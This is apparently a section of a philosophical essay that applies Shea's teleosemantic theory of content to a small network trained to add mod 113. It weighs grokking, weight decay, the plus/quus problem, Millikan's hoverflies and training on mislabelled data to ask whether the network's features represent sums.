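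The rat's swim is an effect of its behaviour in the world, whereas the network's error comes from comparing its output with an answer that someone supplied. This makes training look like imitation, but gradient descent differs from imitation without feedback because each change depends on the network's current output. Shea says that a disposition someone picks up just by watching others, without feedback, has not been stabilized by feedback-based learning, though he allows that cultural evolution may have stabilized it instead. Such imitation doesn't depend on what the learner was doing beforehand, and a program that copied the 3,830 training answers into a table would be a fair parallel.

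*The New Associationism* (Rothschild 2026) supports this view. It describes supervised learning, which is training on examples with supplied answers, as learning from evaluative feedback, because the answers are used to score the system's current performance and correct it. Rothschild also discusses Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who denies that supervised learning happens in nature at all. If Sutton is right, that could matter here, because Shea leaves it to the behavioural sciences to say what feedback-based learning is. Rothschild accepts Sutton's point for supervised learning in its most literal form, but suggests that natural processes may turn problems that arise in nature into supervised ones.

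I think the reply is enough for the learning clause only once the note is added to the clause.

Training then stabilizes the function of not departing from the supplied answers, so the function depends heavily on which answers people supply.

### Those who hold that training confers functions

Several philosophers assume that learning can give internal states functions. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, hold that internal states acquire functions through selection or learning, and that these functions make misrepresentation possible. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) applies Shea's account directly to trained networks, and looks for the stabilized outcomes in whatever causes the weights to change. In the adding network, the gap between the probabilities and the targets causes the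 weights to change.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, make a bolder comparison with evolution. They claim that a weight configuration's function is determined by its role in minimizing the loss during training, much as a biological trait's function depends on what natural selection favoured it for. They consider the objection that mutations are random whereas training moves the weights towards lower loss. They reply that this difference does not matter, because evolution and training are both optimization processes that create a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

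That reply addresses randomness but not a bigger difference between natural selection and gradient descent. Natural selection retains variants that have already lived and reproduced, whereas gradient descent has only one configuration at a time and no rivals to choose from. It calculates a small change to that configuration and replaces it with one that has never been tried. The claim that training retains successful configurations is therefore rather loose, and the comparison with learning from errors better supports the view that training confers functions.

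### Rewards for sampled answers

Reinforcement learning fits the wording of Shea's clause much more easily. Suppose the three-answer network picks an answer at random according to its probabilities, and gets a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A simple learning rule takes 1 for the answer picked and 0 for each of the others, subtracts that answer's probability, and multiplies the result by the reward and the learning rate to get the change in that answer's score. If the network picks 2, the score for 2 rises by 0.2 and the other two scores fall by 0.1 each, as in the table. If it picks 0 or 1, the reward is 0 and no score changes. With 113 equally likely answers, the network would need 113 attempts on average to get its first reward.

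Here the right answer has to occur before training can reinforce it. But after a rewarded attempt, the scores are the same as after one step of supervised learning. On a strict reading of Shea's clause, only the rewarded network would have started to acquire a function. His theory allows history to make such a difference. But he cares about learning because of its natural link with robustness and with internal states that track the world, and that reason seems to apply equally to both networks.

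Butlin (2022) takes a different view in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, where his examples include AlexNet and DQN. AlexNet is an image classifier that learned from labelled pictures to sort images into 1,000 categories. DQN learned to play Atari games from the screen and changes in the score, without being told the correct moves. Butlin holds that both kinds of training confer functions, because both preserve combinations of weights that have the right effects and modify those that do not. He thinks only DQN has goals, because its moves affect what it sees next and it learns to exploit this.

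Training the adding network with rewards would not give it goals by Butlin's standard, because its answer to one pair does not affect which pair comes next. Rewards would make the network fit the wording of Shea's definition more closely but change nothing else about its situation. Shea's account requires functions rather than goals, so Butlin's distinction does not count against supervised learning here.

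### Robustness without surroundings

The adding network easily meets the requirement that a system produce an outcome in response to a range of inputs. It gives the token for 5 for 113 different pairs, and these inputs can differ substantially. For example, (2, 3) and (60, 58) have no active entries in common.

It is much less clear that the network produces right answers in a range of relevant external conditions. A target can move while someone is reaching for it, but once the adding network has its two tokens, only its weights affect the answer. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Shea's view allows content to arise once a system interacts with its environment and learns from feedback. The adding network gets feedback, but its environment is little more than a table of examples. In Shea's discussion of ALCOVE, the environment at least includes objects and boxes.

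Shea contrasts robust systems with a rifle's firing pin. An account of the rifle's local mechanics leaves no pattern out. In a robust system, many different local conditions lead to the same distant outcome, so describing that outcome captures a pattern that separate descriptions of the local conditions miss.

The adding network falls between the two. A description in terms of active input entries would have to list 113 unrelated pairs for each answer, while "it adds" covers all 12,769 pairs at once. The firing pin has no such pattern. But the network's pattern relates tokens to tokens, whereas Shea's examples involve food, places and other things that a system has to deal with at a distance. Treating the sum as the distant thing would assume that the task concerns numbers, which is part of what the theory is supposed to establish.

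Networks of this kind can be robust to internal damage, although Shea's definition concerns external conditions. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares a concentrated and a distributed version of the circuit for addition mod 31, and reports that the distributed one tolerates the deletion of more neurons.

On balance, the adding network's right answers are at best a marginal case of a robust outcome. The network may still have a task function, because Shea says that marginal task functions can support genuine content. He adds that content would probably not be an important explanatory category if all the cases in nature were marginal. So the network's features may have content, but it will explain less than content does in an animal that has to find food in changing conditions.

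### Why the sum features displaced the memorized answers

Even if training stabilizes right answers, that does not explain why the network develops features that track sums. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied fit its training pairs long before it relied on the key frequencies. If only right answers on those pairs mattered, it could have stayed as it was.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, gave an influential explanation. The cross-entropy loss keeps falling after the network's answers are all correct, because it also depends on how confident they are. With three possible answers, if the right one's score leads the others by 2, its probability is about 0.79 and the loss is 0.24. If the lead doubles to 4, the probability rises to about 0.96 and the loss falls to 0.036. Larger leads usually require larger weights, which weight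 decay penalizes. Training therefore favours what Varma and colleagues call efficient circuits, which get high scores from small weights.

Suppose two circuits both produce a lead of 4, but the squared weights sum to 100 in the memorizing circuit and 36 in the general one. With α = 0.001, the weight penalties are 0.050 and 0.018, so the total losses are about 0.086 and 0.054. Both circuits fit the training pairs equally well, so the difference in total loss comes entirely from the size of their weights.

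Varma and colleagues argue that grokking happens when a general circuit is more efficient than a memorizing one but takes longer to learn. They tested this in a simple simulation with both kinds of circuit. When they made the general circuit less efficient, it never grew. When they let both circuits develop equally fast, the network generalized without a delay.

They also explain why the general circuit should be more efficient. A memorizing circuit has to change with nearly every new training pair, which requires additional weight, whereas a circuit that performs addition already handles the new pair. For very small training sets, memorizing should be more efficient. At some larger critical size, the two should be equally efficient.

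From this, Varma and colleagues predicted that networks that had already grokked would go back to memorizing if they were trained further on fewer examples than the critical size. Their experiments confirmed this, and the networks' accuracy on unseen pairs collapsed. They call this ungrokking. It is especially relevant to the question of function because the general circuit had made no mistakes on the remaining examples, and training replaced it because memorizing them was more efficient.

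### What later experiments changed

Later work supports the idea that the size of the weights affects grokking, but not the claim that networks need weight decay to grok. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that grokked on modular addition and subtraction without weight decay, while the total size of their weights kept growing. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) also found that, for addition mod 97 without weight decay, the weights can grow after memorization without harming performance on unseen pairs. These results conflict with Nanda and colleagues' earlier finding that their networks needed some form of regularization.

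*When Data Falls Short* presents its results as evidence against the explanation by Varma and colleagues. The results do refute the idea that the weights have to shrink. But they compare the weights at the start and end of training, whereas efficiency is about how much weight each of two rival circuits needs to produce the same scores. Scores can grow along with weights, so a network with growing weights may still be moving towards a more efficient circuit.

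*Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* found that two other penalties, which favour different kinds of economy, have the same effect on grokking as the usual one. One penalizes the absolute sizes of the weights, which favours having few nonzero weights, and the other favours weight matrices with a simple structure.

The pressure for economy can also be too strong. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports 7,560 training runs on addition mod 23. The runs used squared-error loss instead of cross-entropy, with different learning rates and strengths of weight decay. Some networks only memorized, some grokked, and some learned the training pairs and then forgot them. Compared with the example network that grokked, the one that forgot had about ten times as much weight decay, and the one that only memorized had less than a third as much. Their learning rates also differed,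 so weight decay may not explain all of the difference in outcomes.

Direct interventions provide a better test of causation. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) describes an experiment that rescales the weights after every step to hold their total size at a chosen multiple of the size at which the network normally groks. The paper concludes that the size of the weights controls how long grokking takes.

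The learning rule also matters. *Grokking Can Be Steered* compares learning rules that all fit the training pairs for modular addition. Ordinary backpropagation led to grokking. Feedback alignment, which sends errors back through fixed random connections instead of calculating exact slopes, left accuracy on unseen pairs near zero for 15,000 passes over the data. The paper's explanation is that weight decay normally removes weight that makes no difference to the training answers, but a learning signal that is not a true slope can keep that weight in place. Learning the training answers from errors was therefore not enough to produce a general method in these networks.

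### Can selection for economy support content?

Even if training selected the sum features because they keep the weights small, it doesn't follow that keeping the weights small is their function, which would have nothing to do with sums. Shea's functions are outputs, and small weights are not an output of the network. Similarly, natural selection can favour a fly detector that uses less energy without making the detector represent energy. The energy saving helps to explain why the frog has this detector rather than one that uses more energy, but the detector is still for catching food.

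Goldstein and Levinstein's formula makes this distinction hard to draw. If the function of a weight configuration is its role in minimizing the loss, and the loss includes a penalty for large weights, then keeping the weights small is part of that function. The memorizing circuit also has a role in minimizing the loss, so the formula does not explain why the network's features should represent sums rather than listed pairs. Shea's theory can separate the two issues because it requires first identifying the outcome that training stabilized and then explaining how the network produces it.

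Economy and correctness are also more closely connected than the objection suggests. Weight decay shrinks every weight, whether or not it is useful. In plain gradient descent, training settles only when

slope of the average L with respect to w = −α × w

for every weight w. If w is not zero, neither is the slope, so making that weight slightly smaller would make the training answers worse. Every weight that survives is therefore there because it helps the network give right answers with confidence. A feature that was cheap but useless would fade away.

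The sum features also helped produce right answers on the training data during circuit formation, before they took over. Periodic features also formed when He and colleagues trained networks on all possible pairs, which left no unseen pairs to generalize to. In their analysis, competition between reducing the loss and weight decay drives grokking, and weight decay removes leftover noise and refines features that had already begun to form.

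Correctness explains why the network keeps any method at all, and economy can explain why it uses one method rather than another. Together they can give the internal states content, because on Shea's theory the method determines what those states represent once they have a task to serve.

The unseen pairs are harder to fit into this account. No update compared the network's answer to an unseen pair with a target, so success or failure on those pairs didn't stabilize anything. The network gets them right because an efficient way of answering the training pairs happens to work for them too. Shea distinguishes task functions from side effects that regularly accompany them, and correct answers to unseen pairs look like a side effect unless the outcome that training stabilized was addition itself.

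## Does a finite training set make addition the task?

Nanda and colleagues trained their network on about 3,830 of the 12,769 possible pairs and left out about 8,939. Any function that gives the right answers on the training pairs fits the training data, whatever answers it gives on the rest. Addition mod 3, for example, has only nine pairs. If training leaves out (1, 2) and (2, 2), each could have any of three answers, so nine functions fit the other seven pairs, and only one of them is addition. With p = 113 and 8,939 pairs left out, 113 to the power of 8,939 functions fit, a number with more than 18,000 digits. These are a tiny fraction of all two-input functions on 113 symbols. Liu, in *Grokking Modular Arithmetics*, puts the total for N symbols at N to the power of N².

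One of the remaining functions gives the sum on every training pair and 5 on every other pair. A network that computed this function could have the same loss on the training data as one that adds. So if training gave the network the task of adding, something other than the fit to the data must favour addition over this function.

Training on every pair, as He and colleagues sometimes did, leaves only one function that fits the data. But a list of 12,769 answers and the rule of addition are the same function, so even complete data would not determine whether the network's features represent sums or listed pairs.

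### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke raised a similar problem about people in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose someone has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, this person answers 125. A sceptic suggests that the answer should have been 5, because in the past the person used "+" to mean a different function, quus:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

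Every sum the person has ever done fits quus as well as it fits plus. The sceptic's suggestion that the person meant quus is absurd, but Kripke thinks that if it is false, some fact must make it false.

The sceptic allows the person a perfect memory and access to every fact about their past behaviour and mental life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), most readers therefore take the argument to be about what makes it true that someone means plus, not how anyone could know it. Kripke rejects every candidate he considers. A general instruction in the person's mind does not help, because the sceptic can reinterpret its words in the same way as "+". Dispositions to answer do not help either, because they don't cover numbers too large for the person to take in, and they include dispositions to make mistakes. Kripke's main complaint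 is that a disposition determines what someone *will* answer, while what they mean determines what they *should* answer.

The sceptic concludes that nobody ever means anything by any word. Kripke finds this intolerable and, on Wittgenstein's behalf, offers a way to keep talking about meaning while conceding that the facts the sceptic asked for do not exist.

The adding network avoids one of these difficulties. It accepts only 12,769 pairs, so researchers can record its answer to every one, and its dispositions determine exactly one function. The same is true of a network that has memorized its training pairs and gets almost all the others wrong. A task function is supposed to provide a standard that the network can fail to meet, but if the function this second network computes were also the standard for its answers, it could never make a mistake.

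### Millikan's hoverflies

Ruth Millikan looked for such a standard in biology. In *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990), she argues that to mean plus by "+" is to have the purpose of following the rule for addition. People can't represent all their purposes, because each representation would need a further rule for interpreting it. Some purposes must therefore be unexpressed, and Millikan takes these to be biological. A mechanism's biological purpose is whatever mechanisms of its kind did in the past that explains why they have survived and spread.

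The male hoverfly provides the main example. When he sees a female pass, he turns away from her and accelerates in a straight line to intercept her. His turn follows a rule:

turn = (angle of her image on his retina) − (1/10 of the image's angular velocity) ± 180°

If the image is at 60° and moves at 100° per second, the rule gives 60 − 10 − 180 = −130, a turn of 130°. The fly probably contains no representation of the rule, but his nervous system makes him conform to it.

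Suppose that no female's image has ever crossed a male's retina at between 500° and 510° per second. All past successes then also fit what Millikan calls the quoverfly rule, which matches the hoverfly rule except that the fly does nothing at those speeds. Millikan denies that following this rule is one of the fly's purposes, because no ancestor caught a female *because* his behaviour fitted a rule with that exception. If we can drop a detail without weakening an explanation, that detail isn't part of what explains the result. For example, a coat keeps its wearer warm because it is fur-lined, not because it is fur-lined and red, or fur-lined in the winter.

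Millikan also imagines that all normal males have a blind spot for those speeds and so do nothing. The quoverfly rule would then describe their dispositions exactly, but following it would still not be their purpose, because doing nothing at those speeds never helped any ancestor reproduce. Kripke wanted an account of meaning to explain this difference between what a creature does and what it should do.

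Purposes of this kind can also be new. A rat that falls ill after eating soap acquires the purpose of avoiding things that taste like soap, even if no rat has eaten soap before, because its evolved mechanism for learning about food applies to any taste. Millikan thinks people come to mean plus in a broadly similar way, by applying inherited principles of concept formation to ordinary arithmetic lessons, though she leaves the details to psychologists. The adding network inherited no such principles, so its training would have to supply the purpose.

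### Does the explanation extend to the missing pairs?

Shea uses causal explanation in much the same way. Suppose a frog's ancestors caught only three species of fly. In his view, the frog's detector represents *fly* or *flying nutritious object*, not *a member of one of these three species*, because disjunctive categories rarely figure in causal explanations. He also excludes contents with restrictions that add nothing to the explanation, such as *a fly close enough for light from it to reach the frog*. He offers no general theory of causal explanation to support these judgements, but they show that he allows a function to extend beyond the cases that established it. By analogy, training on 3,830 sums might establish the function of adding.

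Millikan's argument excludes the quus-like rivals more easily than it establishes addition. The analogy rules out the function that gives 5 on every unseen pair, because the clause about unseen pairs made no difference to training and so explains nothing. But addition's answers for those pairs made no difference either. If we remove everything that made no difference to training, we are left with a table of 3,830 answers and no standard for the other pairs.

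Geometry fills this gap for the hoverfly. A male that followed the rule at 505° per second would have intercepted the female for the same reason as at any other speed. Similarly, a fourth species of fly would have nourished the frog for the same reason as the other three. But when the network answers 5 to (2, 3), the loss is low because 5 is the supplied answer, and the fact that 2 + 3 = 5 matters only because somebody used addition to produce the table.

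If the explanation of the network's success includes how the table was made, all the answers are there for the same reason, because the program that made the table added each pair. A random draw chose which pairs to use, and if it had included (60, 58), the answer in the table would have been 5 too. The restriction to training pairs then seems to add nothing to the explanation, just as the restriction to winter adds nothing to the explanation of the coat. If the explanation ends with the table, it contains 3,830 separate facts and no general rule. Neither Millikan's argument nor Shea's settles where the explanation should end.

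It is also unclear what makes one rule simpler than another. Millikan admits she assumes that the quoverfly rule is objectively more complicated, which depends on a distinction between natural and artificial properties. David Lewis defended a similar answer to Kripke in 1983, arguing that adding is more natural than "quadding" because quadding is "worse by a disjunction". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from Paul Boghossian, who sees no obvious notion of naturalness that would cover both the properties in laws of nature and mathematical functions. Biology can describe how flies resemble one another, but it is less clear what would make addition natural in the same sense.

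For neural networks, the size of the weights is a more concrete measure. *Why Do You Grok?* proves that if a network with a single hidden layer of neurons that square their inputs fits its training pairs perfectly, and no weight exceeds a certain bound, it also does well on unseen pairs. It needs far fewer training pairs than networks need early in training, when any learning method that treats all tokens alike must see at least a fixed fraction of the whole table. These networks therefore need larger weights to represent a function that matches addition on the training pairs but differs widely from it elsewhere.

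This helps to explain why training so often leads to addition rather than one of the many other functions that fit the training data. It does not make addition the standard for judging the network's answers, because a network can compute a function efficiently without that function being its task. When there are few enough training pairs, memorizing them is even more efficient than adding.

### Two networks with the same objective

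Two networks with the same design, training pairs and objective can both answer all 3,830 training pairs correctly, though one has memorized them and the other adds by the method of circles. They could be the same network before and after grokking. The network that adds also gets nearly all of the other 8,939 pairs right, while the one that memorized gets about 79 if it does no better than chance.

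Both networks had the same training targets, so it is hard to see how training could have stabilized different outcomes in them. Robustness doesn't distinguish them either, because 3,830 pairs is already a wide range of inputs. If training gives either network a task function, it probably gives both the same one.

If the networks' task function is addition, the memorizing network performs it very badly, because it fails on pairs outside the training set. If the function is only to give the answers supplied in training, both networks perform it perfectly, and the generalizing network's success on other pairs is a side effect.

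On either view, the networks perform the task in different ways. If (2, 3) had not been among the training pairs, the memorizing network would probably have given some other answer, but the generalizing one would still have answered 5. An explanation of how the memorizing network answers (2, 3) therefore has to mention that it trained on that pair, while an explanation of the generalizing network loses nothing by leaving this out. So Millikan's argument about idle complications gives a much clearer result for the networks' methods than for their task. Researchers can check the result about methods by testing each network on pairs it has never seen.

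The generalizing network's feature enters its state for 5 on all 113 pairs that sum to 5, of which training used about 34. Across all possible inputs, when the feature is in that state, the probability that the sum is 5 is close to 1, and the probability that the input is one of the 34 training pairs is about 0.3. Among the training pairs alone, both probabilities are 1, but the feature's response still does not depend on whether the network has seen the pair before. *The sum is 5* therefore explains how the network gets its training answers, and *the input is one of these 34 pairs* adds a condition that plays no part in the process.

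So the generalizing network's features could represent sums even if its only task is to give the 3,830 supplied answers. The memorizing network's internal states are better candidates for representing particular pairs. As with ALCOVE's hidden nodes, what the states represent depends on the method as well as the task. If the objective alone fixed content, the two networks' states would have the same content.

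The networks may have different functions because different pressures shaped their weights. But two networks can have the same objective, including the same weight decay, and still be at different stages, so something besides the objective would have to distinguish their functions. The comparison favours the sum rather than a list of training pairs, but it does not rule out the index of the answer token.

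### Training on false answers

So far, the supplied answers have all been sums, so both descriptions of the task fit every training step. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) separated the two descriptions by training networks on data with some false answers. In their main experiments, the correct answers were sums mod 97, and the networks had one hidden layer of 500 neurons that squared their inputs. The researchers used half of the 9,409 pairs for training and replaced the answers to 35% of these, about 1,650 pairs, with random answers that stayed the same throughout training.

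Without weight decay, the networks learned nearly all the false answers and gave the right sums for nearly all unseen pairs. With moderate weight decay, they learned only some of the false answers, and with strong weight decay, almost none. Under strong weight decay, their accuracy was close to 65% on the training answers and 100% on unseen pairs, and they gave the true sums for the mislabelled pairs instead of the answers they had been trained on. With even stronger weight decay, the networks generalized and then lost what they had learned as their weights shrank towards zero.

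With regularization, these networks first reached high accuracy on all the training answers, including the false ones, and on unseen pairs. Later, they unlearned the false answers, and their training accuracy suddenly fell to about 65%.

To see how one network could do both things, Doshi and colleagues measured how periodic each neuron's weights were. They split the weights into waves of different frequencies and calculated

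(sum of the fourth powers of the wave strengths) / (sum of their squares)²

This score is 4/16, or 0.25, when four waves have equal strength, and 1 when a single wave has all the strength. In the networks that had learned both the sums and the false answers, the neurons fell into two groups, one with high scores and one with low.

Doshi and colleagues then removed neurons one at a time. When they started with the least periodic neurons, accuracy on the false answers fell, but accuracy on unseen pairs and correctly labelled training pairs stayed high. When they started with the most periodic neurons, accuracy on the unseen and correctly labelled pairs fell, but the networks could still give the false answers. So the periodic neurons produced the correct answers for both training and unseen pairs, and other neurons stored the exceptions. A single network trained on one objective had two groups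 of neurons that plausibly differ in content.

Different kinds of regularization removed the false answers in different ways. Weight decay turned most of the memorizing neurons into periodic ones, and so did dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Batch normalization, which rescales the neurons' outputs, left the memorizing neurons in place but reduced their influence. In transformers and in networks with an extra layer, only weight decay removed all the false answers.

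Training on false answers can damage generalization, as it did in the failed networks in Swaroop's experiments. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) examines the same question with cross-entropy loss instead of the squared error that Doshi and colleagues used. It also draws each replacement only from the wrong answers, so none is correct by accident, and tests whether the pattern extends to subtraction and multiplication. Outside arithmetic, *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) examines the "generalization to true labels" of networks that fit randomized labels almost perfectly.

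### Which answer is a success?

When we call answers "true", "corrupted" or "noise", we assume that the original answers are the right ones. Gradient descent uses the same formula for every target. If the training data gives 71 as the answer to 10 and 20, the formula uses 71 as the target in the same way it would use their sum, 30.

| Network | Its answer | If the task is to give the supplied answers | If the task is to add |
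|---|---|---|---|
| No weight decay | 71 | Success | Failure |
| Strong weight decay | 30 | Failure | Success |

For this pair, every error signal in training favoured 71 over 30, so answering 30 never reduced the error. The network with strong weight decay still answers 30, because storing the exception required weight that the decay kept removing and because a method that worked for some 3,050 correctly labelled pairs also gives 30 here.

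Millikan's argument supports the same conclusion. The network without weight decay computes a quus-like function, which gives the sum on most pairs and something else on about 1,650 others. Each of these exceptions changed the weights during training, unlike the hoverfly's exception, which is imaginary. If females whose images moved at 500° to 510° per second had carried a deadly parasite, and males that ignored them had left more offspring, doing nothing at those speeds would have been one of the hoverfly's purposes. By the same reasoning, training stabilized the answer 71 for 10 and 20.

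The case for 30 is that the supplied answers came from a process that mostly adds. A new answer for 10 and 20 drawn the same way would be 30 about 65% of the time, and each other answer about 0.4% of the time. A network that had to match fresh answers would therefore do best by giving the sum. But Doshi and colleagues drew the answers only once, so the networks were trained on the same answer, 71, on every pass.

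The pupil can call 71 a misprint because the answer key is meant to give sums. In the network's case, it is the people who made the data who meant the answers to be sums. Shea's learning clause concerns the feedback that actually occurred, and where the supplied answer differed from the sum, the feedback followed the supplied answer. When all the supplied answers are sums, the two never differ during training, but the feedback still depends on the supplied answer. So unless we appeal to the designers' intentions, giving the supplied answers is the better candidate for the network's task, and addition is the method some networks use to do it.

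## If the task is addition, which features represent sums?

Suppose the network's task is addition, perhaps because its builders intended it to add. Its task function is then to output the sum of its two inputs mod 113. That doesn't settle what its internal states represent, because each one correlates with many things. Shea has several ways of choosing among these correlates, which he illustrates with a frog that catches flies.

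In his simplified version, each of a group of cells in the frog's retina triggers a tongue strike at one location. When a fly passes through location (x, y, z), light from it excites a cell R, and the tongue darts there. R's firing makes it more likely that a fly is at (x, y, z), but also that a little black thing is there, or something that will help the frog to reproduce. Fodor argued that natural selection could not determine whether R represents *fly* or *little black thing* if all the little black things in the frogs' past were flies. Shea replies that selection is a causal process, and that frogs survived because what they caught was nutritious, not because it was small and black. *Something that will help the frog to reproduce* fails because it restates that the catch was useful without explaining why.

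### The input embeddings

Suppose the inputs are 40 and 55, whose sum is 95. The network receives 40 as a row with one active entry, and the embedding maps that row to a point on each of five circles. The embedding's state correlates with both the active entry and the number people use that entry to represent.

If all pairs are equally likely, whether the first number is 40 does not correlate with the sum. The probability that the sum is 95, for example, is 1/113 either way. The training set does contain small correlations, because the random draw included some pairs that start with 40 and left out others. But these are accidents of the draw, so they are not exploitable in Shea's sense.

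The frog example helps us choose between the entry and the number. R may correlate more closely with a pattern of light on the retina than with flies, but Shea holds that it represents the fly. The correlation with the pattern explains how the frog catches flies only because such patterns usually come from flies, while the correlation with flies explains it directly. He looks for this kind of convergence, where the condition a state correlates with is also the one that matters for the task. In the network, the correlation with entry 40 explains correct sums only because entry 40 stands for the number 40. If the task is to add numbers, the correlation with the number explains them directly.

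The original row may still represent the entry. Shea expects systems with several stages to represent superficial features on the way to more important ones, as human vision represents an object's size and shape before classifying it as a fly. The rows are all equally far apart, so they are suited to identifying tokens but not to adding. The embedding is the first state whose arrangement later stages can use for addition.

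The embedding of 40 also correlates with vaguer conditions, such as *the first number is less than 50*. Similarly, every cell in the frog's retina correlates with *there is a fly nearby*. But each cell sends the tongue to a different place, so *there is a fly at (x, y, z)* explains more about how the frog catches flies. Shea turns this into a soft constraint. If a stage can be in one of several mutually exclusive states, and later processing treats each state differently, then assigning each a different content usually explains more. The network treats the embeddings of 40 and 41 differently, which favours *the first number is 40*.

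### The combined-angle features

The ten directions that carry the combined angles take the same values for every pair of inputs with the same sum modulo 113. For example, 40 and 55 sum to 95. On the circle for frequency 14, one of the network's five frequencies, they sit at 344.1 and 293.1 degrees, which add to 637.2, or 277.2 after subtracting a full turn. The inputs 100 and 108 also sum to 95, because 208 − 113 = 95. They sit at 140.2 and 137.0 degrees, which also add to 277.2.

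The trained network only approximates this. Nanda and colleagues found that, along the cosine direction for frequency 14, the two products in the trigonometric identity had weights of 44.6 and 43.6 rather than equal weights. This is compatible with Shea's view, which requires only that a correlation be good enough to explain success.

When the inputs are 40 and 55, the features' state could have any of four contents: *the sum is 95*, *the answer token has index 95*, *the input is one of these 113 pairs* or *raise the score of token 95*.

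The index, like the blackness of the fly, was present at every success but responsible for none of them. Programmers could have stored the output tokens in a different order and rearranged the final weights to match, and the middle of the network would have worked exactly as it does now. The correlation with the index also explains correct sums only if we add that the token at index 95 stands for 95. So if the task is to output sums, *the sum is 95* is the better candidate.

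The list of pairs is harder to rule out. An experimenter can dangle a pellet on a wire to present a little black thing that isn't a fly, but no experiment can separate the list from the sum, because by arithmetic a pair is on the list exactly when it sums to 95. The case against the list therefore has to rest on explanation. Shea prefers natural properties to arbitrary disjunctions, so he excludes a list of three fly species as the content of R. He adds that R correlates with that list only because each species on it is a kind of fly. Similarly, each of the 113 pairs is on the list because it sums to 95.

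The features' other states strengthen this argument, because one rule relates all 113 states. On the circle for frequency 14, raising the sum by 1 turns the point by 44.6 degrees. We can state this rule in one line if the states represent sums. If they instead represent 113 lists of 113 pairs, only the sums explain why one list comes 44.6 degrees after another.

An experiment by Nanda and colleagues also rules out contents that identify the particular pair. When they restricted the neurons' activity to the part determined by the sum of the two inputs, the loss fell by 77%, so any information about the particular pair in the rest of the activity was hurting performance. This does not count against the bare list, since *one of these pairs* doesn't specify which.

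### Reports and instructions

Unlike the other three contents, *raise the score of token 95* is an instruction. Shea calls contents like *the sum is 95* descriptive, meaning that they are correct or incorrect depending on how things are, like the contents of beliefs. Instructions have directive contents, like desires, which are satisfied if the system brings about the specified result and unsatisfied if it doesn't.

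For simpler states, Shea distinguishes directive from descriptive content by how a condition C helps to explain the system's performance of its task. If the explanation is that the state produces C, the state has the directive content *produce C*. If C's holding helps to explain success in a way that doesn't depend on the state producing it, the state has the descriptive content *C obtains*. A state can have both kinds of content. The motor command to raise an arm directs the arm to go up, but leg muscles also tense in response to the command, before any feedback arrives from the arm. This tensing helps to keep the body balanced because the arm will be up, so the command also has the descriptive content *the arm will be up*. Millikan calls such double states "pushmi-pullyu" representations.

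The combined-angle features seem to meet both conditions. Only the final weights lie between them and the scores, so their effect on token 95's score helps to explain why the network gets the answer right. Raising that score leads to success because the sum is 95. But a score matters only because the highest one determines the answer, just as the speed of the wheels in Shea's imaginary vehicle matters only because it moves the vehicle. A better candidate for the directive content is therefore *give 95 as the answer*.

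This directive content cannot replace the descriptive content. Suppose that a fault puts the features in their state for 103 when the inputs are 40 and 55. The network then outputs 103, which satisfies the instruction *give 103 as the answer* but is the wrong answer. The descriptive content, *the sum is 103*, is false, and that explains the failure.

It is less certain that the features have the directive content at all. For ALCOVE, the network that sorts objects into boxes, Shea gives the hidden nodes only descriptive content. Treating them as instructions would repeat what the output nodes do, with less accuracy. This objection is weaker for the adding network, where each sum leads to exactly one answer and the repetition would be just as accurate.

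### Can a state correlate with a number?

It may seem that no state of a network could carry information about sums, because 40 + 55 = 95 is true whatever the network does, and nothing can raise the probability of something already certain.

The relevant condition, however, is a property of the input. Whether the pair sums to 95 varies from trial to trial. If all pairs are equally likely, the probability that a pair sums to 95 is 1/113, or about 0.009, and it rises to nearly 1 given that the features are in their state for 95. Shea's definition of correlational information requires only this change in probability. The pair has the property here, just as a group of objects does in his discussion of brain states that track how many things are in view.

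On Shea's account, a state could represent a sum even if sums cannot cause anything, because the account does not require a state's content to be among its causes. If patches of light on the ground made R fire, and prey usually landed on those patches a moment later, R would still represent the location of prey. A sum can also make a difference to which answer is right. Replacing 40 and 55 with 41 and 54 changes both inputs but leaves the right answer at 95, whereas replacing them with 41 and 55 changes it to 96.

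### What a single circle represents

So far we have treated the ten directions as one vehicle. They form five pairs, each with its own circle, and on any one circle the sums are out of numerical order. On the circle for frequency 14, a sum s sits 14 × s steps round, where each step is 1/113 of a turn. Since 14 × 8 = 112, one less than 113, adding 8 to the sum moves the point back by one step.

| Sum | 14 × sum, mod 113 | Position on the circle |
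|---|---|---|
| 87 | 88 | 280.4° |
| 94 | 73 | 232.6° |
| 95 | 87 | 277.2° |
| 96 | 101 | 321.8° |
| 103 | 86 | 274.0° |

The neighbours of 95 are therefore 87 and 103, and 96 is far away. McCracken and colleagues calculate the spacing for any frequency by finding the number that gives 1 modulo 113 when multiplied by the frequency. For a frequency of 14, the spacing is 105, because 14 × 105 is 1 more than a multiple of 113. A step of 105 is the same as a step of −8.

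Every sum has its own point on this circle, so a perfectly precise reading of the circle would identify the sum. McCracken and colleagues note that networks can learn to add with a single frequency, though they rarely do. The single circle in such a network would have to represent the exact sum. But in the network with five frequencies, the circle for frequency 14 gives token 95 a score of 1 and token 103 a score of 0.9985. If all five circles had equal weight, the total scores would be 5 for token 95, 1.40 for token 103 and −1.97 for token 96. Most of the gap between tokens 95 and 103 would come from the other four circles.

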